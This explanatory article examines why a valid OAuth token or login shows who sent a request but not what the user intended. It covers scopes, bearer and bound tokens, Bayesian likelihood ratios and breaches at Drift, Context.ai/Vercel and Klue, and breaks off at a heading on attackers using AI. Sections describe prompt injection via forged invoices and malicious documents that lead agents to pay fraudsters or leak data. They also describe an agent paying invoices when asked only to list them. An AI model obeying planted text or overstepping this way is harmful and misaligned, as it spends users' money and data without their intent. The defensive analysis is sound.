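# When a Verified Login No Longer Shows Good Intent: AI Agents Acting Through Real User Accounts

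## What does a valid login or token prove about a request?

AI agents are programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software. People connect them to mailboxes, company databases and bank accounts, where the agents work under the authority of whoever connected them. The service that receives a request, such as a bank or mail provider, decides whether to act on it largely by checking which account it comes from and which program or device sent it. A request that passes this check has a *verified origin*. An agent can send a request that has a verified origin but doesn't match the *intent* of the person behind the account, meaning what that person wanted done.

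Suppose Ana runs a small business and uses an AI agent that reads her mail and can send mail in her name and pay supplier invoices from her account. The agent asks her bank to pay a supplier €2,400. The request includes a valid token, and the bank pays. How much the bank has learned about Ana's wishes depends on what it checked before issuing the token.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

*Authentication* means checking who or what is making a request, and *authorization* means deciding what that party may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the digital identity guidelines that American federal agencies follow. Its *Glossary* defines authentication in terms of "authenticators", which are the passwords, phones and hardware keys that belong to an account. When a person shows that they possess and control these, the service infers that they are the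 account's owner. That inference can be wrong, because a thief with Ana's password and her unlocked phone would pass as Ana. The same glossary defines authorization as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes from the requester's attributes.

The glossary mentions intent under "reauthentication", the repeat check during a long session, but this is the user's intent to be authenticated. Neither definition covers whether the user wants to take a particular action, such as paying a certain supplier.

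### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the standard that lets a user allow one program to act on an account held elsewhere without handing over the password. If Ana gave her assistant her bank password instead, the assistant would have to store it and could do everything she can do, and she could cut it off only by changing the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the working draft of the standard's next version, distinguishes four roles. Ana is the resource owner, her assistant is the client, the bank's login server is the authorization server, and the bank's payment interface is the resource server.

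The assistant begins by sending Ana's browser to the bank's login server. The link contains the assistant's client identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address, and a "code challenge", which is a hash of a random secret that the assistant keeps to itself:

`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))`

The bank compares the return address, character by character, with the one the assistant's developer registered, so that an impostor cannot receive the bank's response. The bank learns little from this check about who runs the assistant, because the client identifier is public and the draft does not specify whether or how a bank vets the company behind the assistant.

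Ana now logs in on the bank's own page, so the assistant never handles her password or second factor. A consent screen tells her that the assistant wants permission to view invoices and make payments, and she approves. No other step comes this close to her intent, but it shows the bank only that someone in control of Ana's authenticators agreed to give this client these permissions. The screen showed no payee or amount, because no payment existed yet, and the bank has no record of what Ana told the assistant to do. The bank may not ask for her consent next time, because the draft lets a server skip the prompt on later authorizations if it has enough confidence in the client.

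The bank then sends the browser back to the assistant with an *authorization code*, a voucher that works once and should expire within ten minutes. The assistant's server sends the code directly to the bank, outside the browser, along with the random secret from the first step and any credentials of its own. The bank hashes the secret and compares the result with the code challenge. A match shows that the program collecting the access is the one that asked for it. If the same code is presented again, the bank must refuse it and should cancel anything it has already issued for that code. These checks do not cover what the program does after it gets access.

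The assistant exchanges the code for an *access token*, a digital pass that it presents with every request. When the assistant requests a payment, the payment server must check that the token has not expired, covers this resource, and carries the right permissions, and that the request meets the bank's other rules. The token should also name its audience, the service that may accept it, so that Ana's bank rejects a token meant for her mailbox.

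Hardt and colleagues list as an advantage that the authorization server evaluates its policies once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. For a program with fixed behaviour, it is sensible to avoid repeating the evaluation. When an agent acts for Ana, she takes part in only one decision, at the consent screen, and a payment it makes three weeks later relies on that decision. The draft does allow the bank to apply its own additional rules and reject a request with a valid token.

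Access tokens are deliberately short-lived, so many services also issue a *refresh token*, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token with the same or fewer permissions, without involving Ana. At each exchange, the bank checks that her grant is still valid and that the refresh token belongs to this client. The draft gives an example of a possible policy in which a refresh token's expiry date moves forward as long as the client uses it every seven days. An assistant that works every morning would keep such a token from expiring, even if Ana had forgotten that she connected the assistant. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects refresh tokens to matter more with agents because agents can keep working long after the user's first interaction.

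### What a scope can express

The permissions on the consent screen correspond to *scopes*, short strings such as `mail.read` or `payments.create` that define which operations a token permits. OAuth does not define a common set of scopes, so each service creates its own. In the draft, these strings are meant to be read by programs, not users.

A scope limits what a token can do, provided the service enforces it. If Ana grants only `mail.read`, her assistant can't send a message with that token, however confused it gets. But a scope permits a whole class of operations. *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), an article from Auth0, contrasts the usual sort of scope, `billing:write`, with the sort an agent would need, `billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd`. Auth0 sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in this complaint, but the complaint fits the standard, which describes scopes as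 limits on types of resource and levels of access. Ana would like to authorize payments only to suppliers she already uses, for invoices she has seen, but her bank offers her `payments.create`, which covers genuine and forged invoices alike. Extensions to OAuth can carry finer conditions if both sides support them.

### Cookies, bearer tokens and bound tokens

When Ana logs in to her bank's website, the site gives her browser a *session cookie*, which is similar to an access token. The cookie is a random secret that the browser returns with each request so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. NIST's *Session Management* requires at least 64 bits for such secrets and bases the session's continuity on possession of them. The cookie therefore identifies a browser, and a browser can send requests its owner never meant to make. Cross-site request forgery exploits this without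 AI or a stolen password. In the glossary's example, someone who is still logged in to a bank in one browser window follows a malicious link from an email, which triggers a large transfer.

Ordinary session cookies and many access tokens are *bearer* credentials, which work for whoever holds them. Someone who copies Ana's token from a log file can use it to do anything her assistant can do with it, and nothing in the token lets the bank tell the copy from the original.

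A stolen token cannot be used on its own if it is bound to a private key. The assistant keeps the key, the authorization server ties the token to it, and the assistant must prove with each request that it still holds the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which also lets servers detect the replay of copied tokens. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends that servers use DPoP or an equivalent. Ana's bank can then tell that a request came from software holding her assistant's key, but a request that the assistant makes because of a forged invoice will pass the same check.

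Multi-factor login has a similar limit. Ana's bank asks for a password and a confirmation on her phone, which stops a thief who has only the password. But the check happens once and produces a cookie or token that works without the phone, so anyone who copies it can skip the check. An older edition of NIST's *Session Management* guidance accordingly rated session hijacking as no less damaging than a failure of authentication. The current edition forbids services from treating an access token as a sign that the user is present, unless they have other signals, because the token can remain valid long after the user has left. When an agent is using the account, the user is usually absent. Ana confirmed a login on her phone in March, and the assistant is paying invoices in June. The bank could ask her to confirm each payment on her phone, but many people would then see little point in using the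 assistant.

### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An agent differs from earlier software in where decisions are made. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, defines an agent by its ability to act on decisions made while the model is running. When Ana clicks "Pay" on her bank's website, the click is what South calls "a clear, auditable grant of intent". But when she forwards a long email thread to her AI assistant and writes "sort this out", the assistant has to infer from the thread what she wants and how much she has authorized.

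A language model produces only output such as text, so it acts through *tool calls*, which are structured messages that name a tool and give its arguments. For example, it might call `pay_invoice` with a payee, an amount and a reference. The program around the model reads the message, attaches the access token and sends the request to the bank. The token proves authority, but it is equally valid whichever payee the model picked.

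Developers once had to build a separate connector for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard, gives agents one common way to find and call tools. The specification's current chapter, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The chapter recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Every request must include the protocol version and some details of the client software, but it need not include what the user asked for.

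Authorization in MCP is optional. For web-based servers that use it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prescribes OAuth, with a token on every request and a check that the token was meant for that server. If a tool needs more permission than the agent has, the client requests its old scopes along with the new ones, so an agent's authority can accumulate over time. These rules govern the link between the agent and the MCP server. South points out that the next link, from that server to the mailbox or bank, often depends on custom arrangements.

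*Prompt injection* is text in a page, message or file that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives Ana's requests and the emails her assistant opens in the same input. If an email contains the line "our bank details have changed, please settle this today", the model may report it to Ana or act on it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) list this mixing of instructions with outside material among the reasons agents are hard to authorize. They argue that retrieved text may inform a decision but does not gain the power to approve one merely by entering the agent's context. An access token does not enforce that distinction. *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, an explainer from the security vendor Arcjet, describes a similar case. A user lets an agent read mail and draft replies,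 and a malicious document instructs it to attach confidential data to an outgoing message. The token correctly identifies the user and the agent, and a broad scope for sending mail permits the leak.

### Three ways to give an agent access

How much of this a service can see depends partly on how the agent got in. The easiest way is to lend it the user's own access. The assistant drives a browser in which Ana has already logged in, or uses a token that represents only her, so its requests appear to the bank to come from Ana. This is called *impersonation*, though it implies no fraud, since Ana agreed to it. South finds that services often log an agent's calls in a form indistinguishable from the user's own actions, which leaves an investigator with very little evidence of who acted.

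The ordinary OAuth grant described above is slightly above that level, because the bank can record which client it issued the token to. But a client identifier only identifies a registered application, so the bank cannot use it to determine which model was running, which task it was on, or whether an agent was involved.

A company may instead give the agent a *service account*, which belongs to the software. Under OAuth, the agent then presents only its own credentials, and no user takes part. This works for a nightly job that acts for no particular user, and Arcjet advises against inventing a human user for such cases. It is a poor fit for Ana, because her bank's log would show that an invoice program paid €2,400. Auth0 objects that such an entry cannot be traced to the user request that triggered the action.

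With *delegation*, the token names both Ana, whose authority is being used, and the assistant, which is acting. This is usually done through an OAuth extension called token exchange. South and Arcjet both prefer delegation, and it is plainly the best of the three for working out afterwards who did what. But Arcjet adds that a valid delegation does not prove that the user intended the action.

### What Ana's bank and mail provider can verify

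Suppose Ana connected her assistant through ordinary OAuth grants, one at the bank and one at the mail provider. On that Tuesday the assistant emails the supplier to confirm that the invoice has arrived and asks the bank to pay it. Each service can verify some facts about the request it receives.

| Question | Bank | Mail provider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine, unexpired and meant for this service? | Yes | Yes |
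| Whose account does it act on? | Ana's payment account | Ana's mailbox |
| Which application received the token? | Yes, from its own records | Yes, from its own records |
| Do the granted scopes cover the operation? | Yes, for payments in general | Yes, for sending mail in general |
| Does the sender hold the assistant's key? | Only with a key-bound token | Only with a key-bound token |
| Is Ana present? | No | No |
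| Who chose this action: Ana, the model, or the writer of an email? | No | No |
| Why did they choose it? | No | No |
| Did Ana want it? | No | No |

A payment request that passes all the bank's checks could have come about in several ways. Ana may have typed "pay this one". She may have asked only for a list of unpaid invoices, and the assistant requested the payment without being asked. A fraudster may have sent an invoice on the supplier's letterhead with a new account number. Or a thief may have copied a bearer token and sent the request from another machine, without involving the assistant.

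The bank can still hold the payment because the payee is new or the sum is unusual, but it would have this evidence about the payment even without the token. The evidence that would show whether Ana requested the payment or a forged invoice prompted it is held in several places. The bank has the payment record and the mail provider has the forged invoice, if there was one, but neither can see the other's records. Anything Ana typed is in the assistant's logs, which may belong to a third company.

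## Why was a verified origin taken as a sign of good intent, and when does that fail?

Ana's bank can't observe her intent, and for most of the history of online banking it didn't need to. People who wanted to steal from her mostly lacked her password, so a request made with it was very probably hers. The bank could therefore treat a valid login as evidence of good intent. A formula from probability theory measures exactly how strong such evidence is and shows when it becomes worthless.

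### A valid login as evidence

If 999 of every 1,000 requests to a service are benign, the odds that any one of them is benign are 999 to 1 before the service checks anything. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the odds once a request has passed the check:

`odds of benign after a pass = odds before × P(verified | benign) / P(verified | harmful)`

The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is the share of benign requests that pass divided by the share of harmful requests that pass. A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds that a request is benign by 100, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Nearly all honest customers can log in, so the numerator stays close to 1 and the ratio depends on how often harmful requests pass.

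In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the benign requests, 99% pass verification, and the rest fail because of expired tokens and mistyped passwords. In one scenario, attackers rarely have valid credentials, so 1% of harmful requests pass. In the other, attackers have stolen tokens or work through software that holds valid tokens, and 90% pass.

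| | 1% of harmful requests pass | 90% of harmful requests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests that pass | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Harmful requests that pass | 10 | 900 |
| Harmful share of all passes | about 0.001% | about 0.09% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 99 | 1.1 |
| Benign requests that fail | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Harmful requests that fail | 990 | 100 |
| Harmful share of all failures | about 9% | about 1% |

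The harmful share of verified requests rises ninetyfold between the two scenarios, to about one in 1,100. That is still small, but the check barely reduces the share, from 0.1% of all requests to 0.09% of those that pass. A bank in the second scenario that trusts a payment because it was verified is therefore relying mainly on the fact that most payments are harmless.

The service still has good reason to refuse requests that fail the check. Even when 90% of harmful requests pass, a failure raises the chance that a request is harmful from 0.1% to about 1%. Dropping the check would also change these figures, because attackers without credentials would try again.

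The calculation is simpler for an agent that already holds a token. Ana's assistant attaches the same token to every payment request, whatever prompted it, so P(verified | benign) and P(verified | harmful) are equal and their ratio is 1. If the token has expired, both kinds of request fail equally often, so the ratio for a failure is also 1. These ratios follow from how the software attaches the token, so better data could not change them.

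The result holds only for requests within the token's scope. The bank refuses all others, and a refusal is a useful warning, but paying a forged invoice requires only the `payments.create` scope.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a paper mainly about agents that keep running between tasks, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Such an agent chooses its next action under a standing permission that doesn't list it, so possession of the user's credential is "insufficient evidence that a particular action was authorized". The paper argues for this without testing it, but the likelihood ratio gives the same result for much simpler agents, including one that only pays invoices.

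### Five ways a harmful request can pass

A thief may have a *stolen token*, and a stricter login doesn't help once the service has issued the token. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report* (2026) describes attackers who kept their access to the cloud company Vercel despite password resets and multi-factor login, because nobody revoked the grant behind the token. Binding tokens to a private key helps, but a thief whose code runs on the same machine as the assistant may still be able to use the key there.

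A *deceived user* takes the key step in the attack herself. Ana might type her password into a copy of her bank's page, approve a malicious app with a familiar name, or send money to a fraudster posing as a supplier (banks call this last case authorised payment fraud). Passkeys and hardware security keys protect her from the fake page because they respond only to the site where she registered them. They don't stop the other two attacks, because Ana is on the bank's real page and intends to approve the app or the payment.

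A *deceived agent* acts on a forged invoice or a planted instruction. Security researchers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning that someone without its legitimate authority has led it to use that authority on their behalf. A stronger login for Ana doesn't prevent this. Her mail provider could help by authenticating the invoice's sender rather than Ana, but this check fails if the fraudster has broken into the supplier's real mailbox.

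An *agent that oversteps unprompted* can do harm without an attacker, for example by paying invoices when Ana asked only for a list. Authentication can't detect this because nobody has impersonated anyone. Tighter limits on what the assistant may do would reduce the damage, but those limits are part of authorization.

Finally, the *account holder who means harm* opens an account in their own name and uses it to launder money or send spam. Their requests match their intent, but the intent is bad. Checking documents when the account is opened may deter such people and makes them easier to find later, but their logins are still genuine.

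These cases limit what authentication can achieve. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that come from deceived agents, overstepping agents and malicious account holders. These requests pass authentication as often as benign ones do, so even if a service stopped every other attacker, the likelihood ratio of a pass could not exceed 1/*s*. If *s* is 1%, a pass can multiply the odds that a request is benign by at most 100, and if *s* is 50%, it can at most double them. A check can therefore lose most of its value even if nobody has broken it. As services get better at keeping outsiders out, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from requests that authentication can't stop, and attackers have a reason to switch to those methods.

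### How earlier signals of origin fared

The problem of verified senders with bad intent arose first in email. Mail providers use SPF and DKIM to stop forged senders. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers allowed to send its mail, and with DKIM, the owner's server signs each message. DMARC builds on both and lets the owner tell recipients what to do with mail that fails. Spammers can still pass all three by registering their own domain, publishing the right records and signing everything they send.

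Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, compared how often clean and phishing emails passed authentication checks in mail delivered to thousands of organisations. In January 2020, 30.0% of clean emails passed DMARC, against 10.4% of phishing emails, so clean emails were about 2.9 times as likely to pass. Clean and phishing emails passed both SPF and DKIM at nearly the same rate (10.0% and 10.1%), so passing both was no evidence that an email was clean. The rates for clean mail were probably low because administrators often misconfigure these protocols. The sample excludes emails that spam filters had already blocked. If the phishing they blocked was mostly unauthenticated, the protocols were more useful than these figures suggest.

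More recent figures suggest the same thing, though they come from different companies and years. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports an analysis of 17.8 million phishing emails by the security company Darktrace. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* puts the pass rate for all mail that Cloudflare scanned at 89%. Together, these figures imply that mail in general is about 1.4 times as likely to pass as phishing email. As in the worked example, a failure to pass is stronger evidence than a pass, since 38% of the phishing emails didn't pass, compared with about 11% of all mail.

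Web certificates lost their value as a sign of good intent faster. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers used to mark with a lock icon. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the third quarter of 2017, the security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on almost a quarter of phishing sites, up from less than 3% a year before. Three years later the share was 80%, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2020), while only 66.8% of all websites used encryption by default. The two numbers come from separate surveys, but taken at face value, they mean that websites overall were 0.84 times as likely as phishing sites to use HTTPS, so the lock icon had become very slight evidence against a site.

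The certificates were mostly accurate. Of the 53,189 that PhishLabs examined, 91.3% were "domain-validated", which shows only that the applicant controls the domain name. A phisher who registers a name resembling that of Ana's bank does control that name. Phishers could also get certificates for free, and one free issuer, Let's Encrypt, accounted for 40% of the certificates that phishers used. Google eventually dropped the lock icon from its Chrome browser. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes its reason, that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS".

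Software signatures are harder to get because a certificate authority is supposed to verify a publisher's identity before issuing a code-signing certificate, but criminals got them anyway. *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, studied about 3 million downloads from 2014. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* reports that 66% of the malicious files in that study were signed, compared with 30.7% of the benign ones.

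This ratio can't be applied to software in general, because the researchers collected only files that fewer than 20 of the monitored machines had downloaded so far, and they left out updates from large vendors such as Microsoft. But users would want reassurance about obscure programs in particular, and among these a signature made a file more likely to be malicious. Criminals also seem to have chosen carefully what to sign. Signatures appeared on 85.6% of droppers, which run first on a victim's machine and install other malware, but on only 1.5% of bots. Trend Micro's explanation is that certificates are expensive, so criminals use them on the files that have to get past the first check.

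Estimates of how much signed malware would pass a check today depend on what is counted. VirusTotal (2022), which scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, found valid signatures on 87% of more than a million signed malicious samples. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.33 million signed malware samples and found that about 82% of the signatures were malformed or didn't match the file. It counted some signatures that Windows doesn't recognise as signatures at all, which may explain part of the gap. Most files with these faulty signatures set off a Windows warning about an unknown developer. About 228,000 other samples were signed with certificates from recognised authorities, and to a Windows user these look the same as legitimate software.

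The source of those certificates changed too. Earlier studies had found that most certificates on malware belonged to real developers whose keys criminals had compromised. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) reports that by 2017 the leading source was an underground market in certificates issued to order. In terms of the Ana example, attackers had moved from stealing a token to being the account holder who means harm, which better key protection does not prevent.

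These precedents don't transfer directly to a bank account, because anyone can get a free web certificate but not a token for Ana's account. An attack on software packages in May 2026 is a closer parallel, because the attackers needed someone else's identity.

### The TanStack packages

TanStack is an open-source project that publishes JavaScript packages through npm, the main public registry for such code. Its releases carry *provenance attestations*, signed records of the build system, source repository and automated workflow used to produce each package. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

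The malicious versions did carry valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis from the project that maintains a widely used framework for build security, explains how this happened:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from an outside copy of the project. A misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with the privileges of the real repository.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache of software components, under the label that TanStack's release workflow would look for later.
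3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then read an identity token out of the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named the builder, repository and workflow. A customer who accepted only packages from TanStack's expected builder would still have accepted these. In SLSA's words, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". Ana's bank is in the same position when her assistant pays a forged invoice.

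npm's attestations reach only SLSA Build Level 2, although several reports credited the packages with Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache and that the code being built cannot reach the signing credentials, which would have blocked this route. Even Level 3 doesn't guarantee that whoever wrote the source code meant well. If a project's maintainers approved a malicious change by mistake, a Level 3 build would still produce a valid record for it.

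Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure", a clue that was not in the attestations. Failed runs don't normally publish packages. SLSA estimates that monitoring for this would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard tools for verifying provenance don't check a run's status.

### What the signals were still good for

Engineers who build such systems can fairly object that nobody should have treated a verified origin as a sign of good intent. SLSA defines provenance as a record of what happened and leaves whoever uses the package to decide whether that was good enough. On this view, the signals did what they were designed to do, which was to make impersonation harder, show who was responsible and let defenders block a known source.

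An outsider who uploads a lookalike package cannot produce an attestation from TanStack's repository. A missing attestation is also a strong warning when a publisher normally supplies one. AutoDoc's *Last week I told you to check provenance* points out that the attackers who targeted Axios, another popular package, pushed malicious versions by hand with a stolen token, so those versions lacked the provenance that genuine releases have.

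A signer's identity can be useful even when the mere presence of a signature is not. In the 2014 downloads, Somoto Ltd. had signed 5,652 malicious files and no benign ones. Rahbarinia and colleagues used the signer's name, along with features such as the program that fetched the file, to write rules for classifying unknown software. The rules more than tripled the number of files they could label with high confidence. Luo and colleagues applied a similar idea to email, building a detector that tracks how much phishing each network is currently sending. Over four and a half months, it found 3–5% more attacks that the existing detectors had missed. The gain is modest partly because more than a third of phishing came from reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which no company can realistically block.

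In practice, blocking has been the weaker half of the defence. Certificate authorities can revoke certificates used to sign malware, but they had revoked only 17.56% of those in Zhao and colleagues' data. When the researchers tested the malware samples, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's verification tool. Revoking a stolen certificate can also disrupt its rightful owner, since 78% of the stolen certificates were still being used to sign benign software after the theft. Ana would face a small version of this problem, because revoking her assistant's access would stop the genuine payments as well as the forged ones.

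Both uses also depend on someone discovering the harm by other means. The bank can trace a payment to an account and an application, but only after Ana or her supplier notices that the money went to the wrong place. A good track record is also less reassuring for an agent than for a software publisher. Somoto's name predicted malware because the same company was responsible for every file it signed. Ana's assistant may act on her instructions in the morning and on a stranger's email in the afternoon, so a hundred correct payments are weak evidence that the next one will be correct if a new invoice can redirect it.

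## How have attackers used the access that people granted to AI tools?

The company behind Ana's assistant stores tokens for her mailbox and bank account, along with those of its other customers. A thief who breaks into that company can use all of these tokens without fooling Ana, her bank or her mail provider. Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers reached customers' data in this way through at least three AI products: Drift, Context.ai's office suite and Klue.

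In other incidents, attackers used AI as a tool, and the access they stole often had nothing to do with an AI product. These incidents call for different precautions from break-ins at companies that make AI tools, though news reports tend to call both AI breaches. A business that connects fewer AI tools to its data has less to lose when attackers break into one of those companies, but it is no safer from phishing emails written with AI.

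### Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online database where they keep customer records and support tickets, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens that gave access to those databases.

The break-in started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store source code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to that account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. When Salesloft published these details in September 2025, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

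The thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18. Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes an attacker who exported large volumes of data from many companies and then searched it for secrets, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Larsen, Lin and colleagues judged that the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. Google counted more than 700 organisations as potentially affected.

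Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that was one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack timed to the second. It used Salesforce for customer support and Drift to let website visitors get in touch. On August 12, the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database with the Drift integration's credential. Over the next two days, they studied how the support tickets were organised, counted the accounts and contacts, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. Cloudflare thinks they wanted to keep their requests below the level that would reveal them.

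On August 17 the attacker came back from a different server and exported the text of the support tickets in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Twenty-four seconds later they deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct it from other logs. Cloudflare had never asked customers to put secrets in support tickets, but some had pasted them in while troubleshooting. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 working credentials for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

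Cloudflare learned of the attack from Salesloft and Salesforce, which revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20 and told Cloudflare why on August 23, eleven days after the first login.

To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from an application that Cloudflare had approved, and the token was genuine. Other evidence was suspicious, however. The requests came from rented cloud servers and, at some victims, through the anonymity network Tor. Some carried a software label that included the words "Multi-Org-Fetcher", an unusual name for a website chatbot. The sender chooses this label, so a more careful attacker would have changed it.

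Cloudflare recommends that companies accept a vendor's token only from known network addresses. Allowing only Drift's own addresses would have blocked the attacker's requests. But one of the two servers the attacker used against Cloudflare was on Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let that server in. Even the stricter rule would not have stopped an attacker who could send requests from Drift's own servers.

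Narrower permissions would have been enough in that case too. If Cloudflare needed Drift only to pass on messages from visitors, the integration did not need to read every old support ticket. Cloudflare advises other companies to give each outside application the least access it needs.

In the same breach, narrow grants limited the attacker's access to email. Google's first advisory, on August 26, repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to users' mailboxes, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At each company, the tokens could open only the mailboxes that people had connected to Drift. Google revoked them and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift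 as possibly stolen.

Nobody had notified Elastic, a software company, but it investigated because it knew that it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the attacker may have had access to one of its mailboxes through Drift Email.

None of these accounts suggests that Drift's language model did anything wrong. Stealing the same tokens from an ordinary scheduling program would have given the thief the same data. The second large case is more closely tied to AI, because the user granted such broad access so that agents could work in other applications.

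### Vercel and Context.ai

In June 2025, the start-up Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents helped people write documents and build spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) stresses that Vercel was not a customer. The employee was using a consumer product, and Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently let one person grant these permissions on a company account.

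The published dates for the attack have changed as the companies learned more. In an earlier version of its analysis, Trend Micro put the start at around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the product. It now puts the start at about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. The later date fits better with the companies' own statements.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. In April it learned, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens. Both companies published statements on April 19.

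Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These systems held customers' "environment variables", which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and access keys. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read it back. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked this way.

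Neither company explains how a token for some of the employee's data led to control of the whole Google account. In general, someone who can read a person's mail may be able to get into their other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. Ana's assistant needs to read her mail to find invoices, so a thief with its token could also read any reset link that arrived.

At each stage the attacker appeared to have legitimate access. The attacker presented Google with a token that the employee had approved, then used an employee's account in Vercel's systems. Vercel does not say what first raised suspicion. Its investigators later reviewed records of network requests and of who had read which variables, and found a small number of affected accounts beyond the limited group they had first identified. They also found some compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the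 incident. Vercel closed the case on October 16, six months after disclosing it. The damage may have been wider outside Vercel, which warned that the theft at Context.ai could affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

Vercel says that the incident originated at Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the Vercel settings that let an employee approve such broad access. Each company has an interest in emphasising the other's part, but both points are sound. Vercel could not protect Context.ai's servers, but two controls of its own would have limited the harm. Requiring an administrator to approve outside applications would have blocked the grant or at least brought it to someone's attention. Making secrets unreadable by default would have left the attacker less to take, and Vercel has since strengthened the defaults.

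### Klue

Klue collects information for its customers' sales teams about their competitors. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes Klue as an AI platform with about 500 customers. Many of those customers had let Klue connect to Salesforce or to Gong, a service that stores sales conversations.

The security company Huntress (2026) was one of the victims and published a detailed report. Klue had created a credential for a prototype integration and left it active after abandoning the project. The attacker used that credential to get into Klue's systems and, on June 11, 2026, installed code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Klue noticed unusual network connections the next day. It quickly deactivated all its customers' tokens and suspended nine integrations.

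The response was much faster than in the Drift case, but the attacker still copied sales records from dozens of organisations, according to Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026). A second criminal group later threatened to publish details of victims and named nearly 200 companies, a number that Huntress could not verify. Huntress itself lost business contacts, price quotes and sales correspondence, but no passwords or payment card data. In its *Cybersecurity Alert*, FINRA warned the American brokerage firms it oversees that the extortion campaign was continuing.

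Klue sent a general warning on June 13 that did not identify the affected customers. Three days later, several Huntress employees received an email with the subject "top secret email" that gave the company 48 hours to respond. The email passed SPF and DMARC checks because the extortionists had sent it through an Australian retailer's real mail server. Huntress then searched its Salesforce and Gong logs and confirmed the theft.

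The logs contained signs of misuse that the logins did not. Nearly all of the malicious requests to Salesforce had either no software label or the number 5238 in its place. Microsoft (2026) found the same pattern in a series of thefts from Salesforce customers, where attackers copied records in bulk without triggering the usual warnings about suspicious sign-ins. Microsoft recommends monitoring what an application does after it connects, and sells a product that does this. The advice fits the evidence from Cloudflare and Huntress, which both reconstructed the thefts from queries and exports.

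Deleting the old credential would have closed the route this attacker took. Limiting how many records Klue's integration could read at once might have reduced the losses however the attacker got in.

### When the attacker uses AI

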